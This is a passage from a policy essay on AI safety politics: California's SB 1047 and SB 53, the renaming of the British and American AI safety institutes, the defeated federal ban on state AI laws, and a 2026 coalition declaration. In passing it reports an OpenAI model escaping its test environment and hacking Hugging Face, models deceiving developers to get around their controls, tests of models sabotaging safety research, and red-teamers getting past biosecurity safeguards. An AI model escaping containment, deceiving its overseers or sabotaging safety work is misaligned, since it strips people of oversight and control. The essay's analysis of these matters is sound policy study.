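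Newsom's decisions are easier to reconcile if he mainly cared about how much the bills demanded. A badly drawn threshold does less damage if a company that crosses it only has to publish documents than if it might have to withhold a product. In 2024 Newsom had also approved a law that makes developers publish information about their training data, and he did so without first setting up a special expert group. That law has nothing to do with catastrophe, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests he didn't need much persuading to accept disclosure rules.

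Weaker duties also explain most of the change in industry's position. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and pointed out that it and several rivals already did much of what the new bill required. The Chamber of Commerce had listed the 2024 veto among its "major policy wins" (CalChamber, 2024). It never fully supported SB 53, but there was less in the bill for it to oppose.

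My best guess is that the lighter duties mattered most and the working group second. The group gave Newsom a respectable way to return to the subject just after his veto, and it gave Wiener a list of measures that the governor's own experts had recommended. But its authority was limited, since legislators dropped independent audits even though, according to the committee, they fitted the group's emphasis on outside evaluation. Two bills can't settle the question, and nobody tried putting a bill as strict as SB 1047 through the same process, which would have taught us more.

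This only partly supports the instrumental reply. As with OpenAI's board, the outcome depended on acceptance by those with the power to stop the effort, in this case a governor and the companies he listened to. SB 1047 failed even though the public was already on the advocates' side. In a poll by one of the bill's own sponsors, 77% of Californians supported making companies test their models for safety risks.

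### What the compromise cost

SB 1047 had much stronger rules than SB 53 but never came into force. Geoffrey Hinton, who supported SB 1047, had asked for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and SB 53 is weak by that standard. Someone who cares only about survival should compare what each option was likely to achieve. If a bill as strict as SB 1047 had a one in five chance of getting Newsom's signature in 2025, SB 53 was the better choice as long as it provides more than a fifth of the protection the stricter bill would have provided. One in five seems too high, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier.

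Whether SB 53 provides even that much depends on what developers would have done without it. Anthropic argued that competition might otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, much as in the race model. A law that makes every large developer keep its published promises could help. But SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic had already dropped its pause commitments by then, so this isn't a remote possibility.

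The comparison also leaves out how a weak law affects later ones. Critch thought lawmakers could improve an existing law more easily than start from nothing, and later state laws give this view some support. New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as SB 1047 did, and Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). But California legislators may feel they have dealt with the subject. SB 53 also overrides any rules on catastrophic AI risk that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

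SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but its first year provides little evidence of whether it makes anyone safer. Several large developers already published safety frameworks and test results before the law required it, so continuing to do so isn't evidence that the law changed their behaviour. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until 2027, and they will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which company had a problem.

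Those summaries could miss incidents as serious as the one in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Under the 2025 law, if such an escape doesn't injure anyone or cause enormous damage, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. SB 1047 would have required a report if the model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

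California's Department of Justice expected to need only eight staff, including secretaries, to enforce the law by reviewing reports, investigating companies and bringing cases against some of the richest firms in the world.

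## When governments dropped fairness from AI safety: the British and American institutes

While California's safety advocates looked for allies who worked on other issues, the British and American governments in 2025 narrowed the work of their public AI safety institutes to security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By late 2026 the British institute had a growing budget, and the prime minister had quoted its warnings. This counts against the view that neglecting fairness always weakens work on preventing catastrophe.

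### What Britain gave up

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI for chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

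Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name fitted what the team had always done. His department would handle bias elsewhere, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination in AI. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body, but he cited no survey.

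American politics may also have played a part. That same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international AI agreement at a summit in Paris. According to Fortune (2025), Kyle sounded very much like the Trump administration, which had been telling other countries not to be risk-averse about AI. Kyle didn't give American politics as a reason in his statement or his letter.

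Critics objected at once. According to The Independent, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had cut from the remit. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and saw a "real risk" that inaction would turn the public against AI. His argument is a version of the instrumental reply, though his concern was public support for AI in general, not extinction.

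Britain still worked on some present-day harms. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, which would look for ways to stop people using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The government had thus moved from bias and speech, which divide political parties, to crimes that nobody defends. It also kept AISI working on the risk that matters most to AI safety. Kyle told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that AISI would be critical to dealing with it.

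### What followed in Britain

The new name didn't immediately bring more money. DSIT, Kyle's department, planned to cut AISI's budget from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in each of the next four years. The big increase came in October 2026, when the government promised another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. By then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and ministers were worried about cyber and biological attacks. Those incidents explain the timing much better than the name change twenty months earlier.

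AISI also has staff and access that few governments can match. In a January 2026 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said AISI had more researchers than any similar body in the world. In June a minister told the Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

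Much of AISI's research is about control. In February 2026 it announced that its Alignment Project had chosen its first 60 projects and had £27 million in total funding. By May, it had also tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research. Other studies are closer to everyday life, such as one on why chatbots flatter their users and a large set of experiments, published in *Science*, on how AI persuades people. So the institute still studies some of AI's effects on society, which fits Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change much. This continuity also makes Britain a weaker test of the instrumental reply, because if AISI never did much work on bias, dropping the subject can't have freed many researchers or lost much expertise.

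### The American centre

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He didn't mention bias or fairness, and gave no example of censorship. Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised to free innovators from standards imposed in the name of national security but also to keep their systems secure by national security standards.

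CAISI continued to test commercial AI systems under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. It also became industry's main point of contact in the government, and took on the task of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. These duties could conflict. An official who has urged the EU to regulate a company less strictly may not want to publish an alarming test of that company's product.

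The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI's list of duties doesn't mention an AI system escaping human control, except perhaps where it refers to covert, malicious behaviour in systems built by America's adversaries. A strict reading of "demonstrable" excludes any danger that hasn't yet occurred, which in 2025 included most of what people in AI safety feared. People who want to narrow a remit to protect work on catastrophe can't be sure that ministers will remove only fairness.

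CAISI's later record is poor. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after he was selected (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and still has no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

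It has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, the first test from a research agreement it announced with the centre in February 2025, before either change of name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried them on about 30 models. The models usually answered even the questions they recognised as possibly dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This finding is useful to governments, but it came twenty months after the agreement was announced.

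### The case that narrowing protected the work

A government institute needs money from ministers and goodwill from companies. Bias and free speech divide political parties in a way that nerve gas does not, so an institute that handles both bias and nerve gas can lose its work on nerve gas because of a fight over bias. On this argument, somebody else should handle bias. In the general formula, fairness work would lower the chance of survival if this institute did it, even if the same work helped elsewhere.

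The American case fits this argument best, because the administration saw the old institute as a cover for censorship and might well have closed it. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the reform. He wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the "continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name" reflected support from both parties, industry and the public. A year later a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a Republican's bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It's hard to imagine the same Republican doing this for a body known for policing bias, when state rules on AI were also under partisan attack.

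In Britain the danger is less obvious. Sunak's party created the institute and Labour kept it, so both parties already supported it. If Kyle was right that its work had never centred on bias, opponents also had little to attack. The change may still have made it easier for AISI to work with the American government, or with companies that wanted to please it, but there is little evidence for this.

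We can't observe how either institute would have developed under its old remit, so the closest available comparison is between the two countries. Both governments narrowed their institutes' remits within four months of each other. The British institute now briefs the prime minister, while the American one has lost two directors in a year and stopped publishing. The narrowing doesn't seem to explain this difference, which probably came from something the two countries didn't share, such as how much their leaders wanted independent advice on AI.

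Records or testimony about the decisions themselves would be better evidence. The protective argument would have strong support if they showed that Lutnick's officials drafted a plan to abolish the institute, then withdrew it once bias and speech were removed from the institute's remit. It would also have strong support if a similar body elsewhere had kept its fairness work and then lost its budget because of it.

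### The case that it cost something

The losses are harder to see than a change in budget. An institute that stops working on discrimination gives civil rights groups and consumer advocates, who know how to lobby, less reason to defend it. It may also lose people who understand what happens when a benefits office starts using an AI system.

The change may have damaged trust as well. Lord Holmes, who has been pressing for a British AI law, lists it among the causes of declining public trust and calls the new name "not helpful" in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which it saw as a sign that the government would now concentrate on military and security uses of advanced AI. It argued that such systems carry risks to national security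 because they are easy to attack. If that's right, an institute that calls itself a security body could make it easier to use unreliable AI where mistakes are most dangerous.

None of this shows that trust in AISI fell. Showing that would have required surveys about the institute from before and after February 2025, and most people have probably never heard of it. General polls about AI can't settle the question, because much else happened in those two years. Other signs that the change did damage would be resignations over it, or a bill to strengthen AISI that failed because groups like the Ada Lovelace Institute didn't support it.

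Some of the harm may fall outside the institutes if no other body takes over the fairness work that AISI dropped. One witness told a UK parliamentary committee that existing laws on equality, human rights and data protection apply to AI as to any other technology. But another told Parliament that Britain's regulators "are not well resourced or empowered to address AI". If regulators fail to catch the next biased benefits system, the public may blame AI policy as a whole, including the part meant to prevent catastrophe.

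### A thriving institute and a growing danger

AISI's success as an organisation doesn't show that it has made anyone safer. The best evidence that it has comes from tests of the safeguards meant to stop models from giving dangerous answers. AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in the newer of two leading systems released six months apart. They still found a way through the safeguards of every system they tested. In a factsheet, the UK government credits AISI's findings with helping companies strengthen such safeguards, but the companies also test their own models, so AISI's share of the improvement is unclear.

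AISI can find a weakness in a model without having the power to act on it. In the June 2026 exchange in the Lords, one member said AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The member asked whether the government would let AISI delay or prevent a launch. The minister didn't dispute the account. She replied that AISI's tests had helped the government advise companies and regulators on their defences, and that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI's risks in their own sectors.

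The models came off the market, but neither institute removed them. According to another member, President Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access for all non-US citizens, and the minister said the models had since become unavailable worldwide. A third member understood that the White House had acted in response to security flaws, using existing laws. British ministers could only say that they were in touch with Washington.

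AISI's influence at home has grown since then. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee part of a letter in which the institute warned that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute called this belief highly uncertain, but also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham said he wanted the G-20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

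This is the strongest argument for AISI's narrow remit. A small body of scientists told a head of government that people might lose control of AI, and he repeated the warning in public and proposed to act. He might have paid less attention if the same scientists had also been ruling on biased hiring software. But the letter also reports that the danger has grown while the institute prospered.

### Accepted by whom?

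AISI's support so far has come mostly from ministers, legislators and AI companies. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, and a government can fund it without consulting voters. That support has been enough for an advisory body, but a body that could order a popular product off the market would need much wider acceptance.

Britain may be moving in that direction. In October 2025, a member of the Lords asked whether AISI would get binding powers and was told that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A few days later, researchers and lawmakers at an event in Parliament called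 for licences for advanced AI and a legal footing for AISI (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026).

AISI has had little practice at answering to people outside government. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet it for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. AISI took almost two months to reply and then proposed a date when members would be away. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." This could just be bad scheduling. But job losses are outside AISI's remit and among the harms voters care about most, so AISI would need the goodwill of a committee that investigates them if Parliament ever voted on giving it the power to stop a launch.

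The American centre has a more basic problem. It stopped publishing its results, so outsiders could no longer tell whether it was finding dangers and keeping quiet or finding nothing. US road safety officials, by contrast, publish their crash-test results, which lets drivers judge both the cars and the officials. Some people argue that moving closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Both could happen, which would make the centre more secure but give the public less reason to believe it.

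## The defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws

In June 2025, the month Lutnick renamed the American institute, he also backed a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In the United States, only state governments were then making headway on rules against catastrophic AI risks. SB 53 was moving through California's legislature, and New York had made what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called "significant progress" on a safety bill modelled on SB 1047. The ban that the House of Representatives had passed would have made both bills unenforceable.

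The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Most of its opponents wanted to save laws about children, artists or consumers. If they also saved the states' power to guard against catastrophe, this is one of the best real examples of the instrumental reply.

### A ban inside a budget bill

The ban was a short provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts, which the House passed in May. With a few exemptions, the ban covered every state law "regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later admitted she hadn't known the ban was in it.

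A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. States that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI and broadband would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

This satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian but gave opponents another argument. According to Axios, they warned that states that kept regulating could also lose their share of an existing $42 billion broadband programme. The new fund came to about $10 million per state, which California could easily have refused, but the average share of the $42 billion was more than $800 million.

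### Who objected, and why

Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose the ban before the House vote. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against it. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Seventeen Republican governors later opposed the ban too. The Markup lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the other opponents.

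Democrats on Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee collected many of the objections in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The table lists some of them, along with the reasons the governors and state legislators gave.

| Who objected | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|
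| Republican governors | States' power to protect their citizens |
| State legislators | Laws on consumers, patients and artists, and the freedom to respond to new problems |
| American Civil Liberties Union | Protection from discrimination in housing, credit and jobs |
| AFL-CIO union federation | People's ability to take AI companies to court under long-standing common law |
| Dockworkers' union | State laws on automation at work |
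| Songwriters of North America | Musicians' control over their work and likeness |
| Institute for Family Studies | Bans on pornographic deepfakes |
| Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety | State rules for self-driving cars |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | States' ability to act while AI advances too fast for a ten-year freeze |

Only Amodei's reason has much to do with how powerful AI might become. Some religious conservatives had a related worry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that evangelicals object to anything that might supersede human beings, whom they believe God made in his image. But senators rarely heard that argument.

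Even the groups that worried about catastrophe mostly talked about other harms. Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, warned of deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly. The Future of Life Institute wrote about protecting "our families, jobs, and communities". Soares thinks it is dishonest to play down extinction, but his objection is weaker when a group is opposing a bill than when it is proposing one. The ban would have blocked laws on deepfakes, so opponents could fairly list that among its faults, whereas a group that proposes a law has to explain what the law is for.

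### A deal that lasted a day

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's loudest Republican critic in the Senate. Her state's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry had championed, restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. She also campaigned for children's safety online. But she was willing to let a ban block other state laws. Axios (2025) reported that in late June she privately offered Cruz a shorter ban with exemptions.

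On Sunday 29 June they reached a deal. The ban would last five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, but not laws on catastrophic risk. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), Blackburn said she was pleased to protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". She also thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

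That night, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a short analysis arguing that the exemptions probably wouldn't work. The new text listed the laws Blackburn cared about as examples of "generally applicable" laws, but it protected such laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law against using AI to clone singers' voices would burden hardly anyone except AI companies, so it would probably fail that test.

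Blackburn's side could have argued that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely, partly because a comma separated the condition from the whole list. Even if a court eventually agreed with Blackburn, companies could keep the ELVIS Act tied up in litigation until then.

Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis attacked the deal the same day on Bannon's *War Room* show and reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times.

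Late that night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). States had passed laws that Congress had not. After four o'clock on Tuesday morning, 1 July, the Senate voted to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

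### What AI safety groups contributed

LawAI's analysis was probably the most useful thing anyone in or near AI safety did. Within hours of the deal's release, it showed child-safety and artists' groups that the deal would fail them, while they still had time to act. In this case, people concerned with advanced AI first helped the groups concerned with present harms, and those groups' influence then helped save state laws of every kind.

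Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety laws, worked on the wider campaign. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, MacKenzie writes that ARI helped organise the state legislators and a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups, gathered over 25,000 petitions from voters, and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. The press conference may have mattered most, because Democrats already opposed the ban.

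This is ARI's own account, and other groups did similar work. Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy, organised more than 140 groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Issue One, a political reform group, says it mobilised over 60,000 people.

Transformer suggested that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, ARI, LawAI and their allies. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told The Verge that the result was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. These explanations are compatible. Bannon and Davis complained about a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end protections for children and artists, the same flaw LawAI had described the night before. Nobody has shown that they got the point from LawAI, but a caller with a specific complaint is harder to dismiss than one who just dislikes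 Big Tech.

### Would the ban have failed anyway?

The final margin greatly overstates the opposition. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which supported the ban, says the vote "merely reflects an agreement to drop the issue" for the sake of the larger bill. According to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn hadn't backed out. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the Carnegie Endowment also called the episode a "near-miss".

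The outcome seems to have been close. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so if all 47 Democrats voted to remove the ban, they needed four Republicans to join them. Woolf names three who had rebelled: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Blackburn would have given them a majority of 51 to 49. Without her the vote would have been tied, and a tied amendment fails unless the vice-president votes for it.

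Susan Collins, another Republican, co-sponsored the amendment to remove the ban, according to Inside Privacy. She might therefore have been the fourth vote even if Blackburn had kept to the deal. But Collins may have co-sponsored it only because the deal had collapsed.

The House could also have stopped a five-year ban. It had to approve the Senate's changes, and it passed the final bill by only 218 votes to 214. Two more Republican votes against the bill would have defeated it. Greene had said she would vote against it if the ban stayed in, but she might have backed down rather than help defeat the president's most important bill.

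Perhaps support for states' rights would have been enough to defeat the ban, even without any concern for children or artists. Some lawmakers would have resisted a ban on state laws about almost anything. Greene called the ban a "violation of state rights", and at a press event reported by Pluribus News, a Wisconsin Republican asked Congress not to "put handcuffs on the laboratories that the states are". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* argues that the debate was about federalism as much as AI.

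Federalism probably explains several of the votes, but concern about present-day harms explains Blackburn's. On Sunday she agreed to a five-year ban on state AI laws, provided that children and artists kept their protections. She changed her mind on Monday, when it seemed that they wouldn't. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), she described the result as a win for "Children, Creators, and Conservatives".

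Transformer bets that a ban covering only AI safety laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports this, since she had been ready to give up those laws. T_W, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, says we can't know what would have happened otherwise, but thinks there was a real chance that the five-year ban would have narrowly passed if no one had raised concerns such as privacy.

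Concern about present harms probably helped preserve the states' power over catastrophic risk, but only because Cruz had put both kinds of law under the same ban and drafted the exemptions badly. If he had exempted laws protecting children and artists without conditions, he might have kept Blackburn's support. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because California could have turned down the $500 million fund and kept its laws, unless the administration could have taken back the older broadband money.

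### "Woke AI"

Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" who, he said, wanted states to "mandate woke AI". He didn't mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed the ban.

Earlier in the fight, Cruz gave a speech condemning both SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, as too left-wing and Colorado's AI law as "the left's DEI police", referring to diversity programmes (Daily Caller News Foundation). Colorado's law was about discrimination, but SB 1047 had nothing to do with diversity. People who advise AI safety advocates to keep away from fairness worry about this kind of attack.

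The attack failed in July 2025, when 17 Republican governors made it hard to present opposition to the ban as a left-wing cause. AI safety probably couldn't have avoided the attack by choosing different allies, because California Democrats wrote and passed SB 1047, and that alone may have been enough for Cruz to make it. Trump still used the slogan in November, when he attacked "Woke AI" on social media while demanding another attempt at pre-emption, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*.

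### From Congress to the courts

House leaders planned to try again by putting the ban in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general objected in a letter announced in NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) noted that the laws at stake now included California's newly signed law on catastrophic risk. Trump backed the plan loudly, but Republican leaders dropped it in December. ARI pointed out that the pressure on them had come from outside their party as well, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

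Trump then tried to act without Congress. The table lists the main attempts from then on, mostly as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | The task force joined a lawsuit against Colorado |
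| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law passed |
| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting laws like Colorado's | Still only a proposal |
| June 2026 onwards | Bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to pre-empt some state laws on AI developers | Not passed, and under revision |

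Only the executive order has clearly helped weaken a state law. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was meant to stop AI from discriminating in housing, employment and education. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The same day, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it.

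No court decided whether the law was valid, because Colorado replaced it in May. The new version relies mainly on notifying people, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Industry had been pressing Colorado to change the law before Trump's order, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the law's replacement.

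The alliance of 2025 had little power over any of this, because it relied on letters, petitions and phone calls to senators who were worried about their next election, and a lawsuit doesn't require a Senate vote. EPIC opposed each federal move and argued that neither the president nor the commission could override state law, but it couldn't make Colorado keep fighting. The order's other steps went more slowly, and K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) described parts of the order as stalled in May.

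### Did the same alliance hold?

Until the defence bill, every group in the alliance had something to lose. But in 2026, the administration's lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal targeted laws like Colorado's, which mattered most to people in AI ethics, while SB 53 stayed in force.

The proposals in Congress mainly threatened state laws on catastrophic risk. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the recent laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would not affect state protections for children or rules for companies that use AI.

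This is close to the narrow ban that Transformer thought would have passed in 2025. A parents' group could accept it without losing its state's chatbot law. The White House also seems to have tried to win such groups over. Its March framework combined child safety with pre-emption. Feedbagel's *Big Tech's last-ditch push for federal AI preemption before midterm elections*, a summary of a news report, calls the result a "shotgun marriage" between child safety and AI boosters.

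There is a little evidence that the allies stayed together. Encode announced that more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters had signed a petition asking Trahan not to cosponsor a bill banning state AI laws. ARI and Encode supported the petition, as did the consumer group Public Citizen and Design It For Us, a youth group that had fought the 2025 ban to protect young people online. But the petition described the bill as a ban on state AI laws, so its supporters may not have thought the laws they cared about were safe. The listed supporters also did not include the unions, churches and Republican governors who had made the 2025 alliance so broad, although Republican governors would have been little help in a campaign aimed at one Massachusetts Democrat.

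AI safety groups might also accept pre-emption on the right terms. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said in June 2025 that there was "room for a debate" about overriding some state laws if Congress passed a national framework. That position is reasonable for someone who cares about survival, since one strong national law could do more than weak laws in three states. Carnegie similarly told Congress that it could claim authority over AI more credibly if it took public safety seriously. But the 2026 draft offered too little in exchange for pre-emption. One safety group said it did not do enough about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

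Blackburn had never opposed pre-emption in principle either. In 2025 she objected to blocking state laws before Congress passed its own protections, and in March 2026 she released a 291-page draft of a national AI law, as Proskauer reports. Allies who had agreed only that the states should keep their powers for now would have to agree on what should replace those powers.

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an explanation of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption". This would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. The petition, the election or both may have influenced her. A floor would let Illinois keep its yearly audits if they counted as more protective than the federal rules. Nobody has settled who would decide that, and a company facing an audit would have good reason to take the question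 to court.

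## The alliances and elections of 2026

In 2026 some of the groups that had defeated the federal ban on state AI laws took on the harder task of agreeing on what the law should require. Meanwhile, political groups, many funded by AI companies, investors and employees, spent more than $70 million on the elections for the Congress that may have to write that law.

### Thirty-three principles

The broadest alliance formed around the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its supporters ratified 33 principles in New Orleans in January and published them in March. One would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely. Others would require off-switches and forbid AI that copies itself or resists being shut down. The rest cover subjects such as chatbots that exploit children's feelings,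 AI monopolies and privacy. One principle calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for banned products aimed at children, so it appeals both to parents and to people who fear extinction.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters of the declaration, including the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also endorsed the declaration.

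Hardin, who works for the Institute, says the coalition wrote the text over several workshops. This process was more open than the drafting of the 2023 pause letter. It may have helped win over Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of extinction warnings, who endorsed a declaration that would ban superintelligence.

AI safety gained the most from this alliance. Unions and churches now backed a ban on superintelligence, and the Institute began spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. The unions, churches and parents' groups got a well-funded campaign that included their concerns alongside its own. But supporters only had to agree with the "spirit" of the principles, so a teachers' union that signed out of concern about chatbots hasn't promised to lobby for a ban on superintelligence.

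The declaration does not mention bias or discrimination, the central subjects of AI ethics. It also does not mention AI's energy use or paying artists for their work. Leaving out discrimination may have made it easier to include Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, at a time when Republican leaders were attacking "woke AI".

### Two days in September

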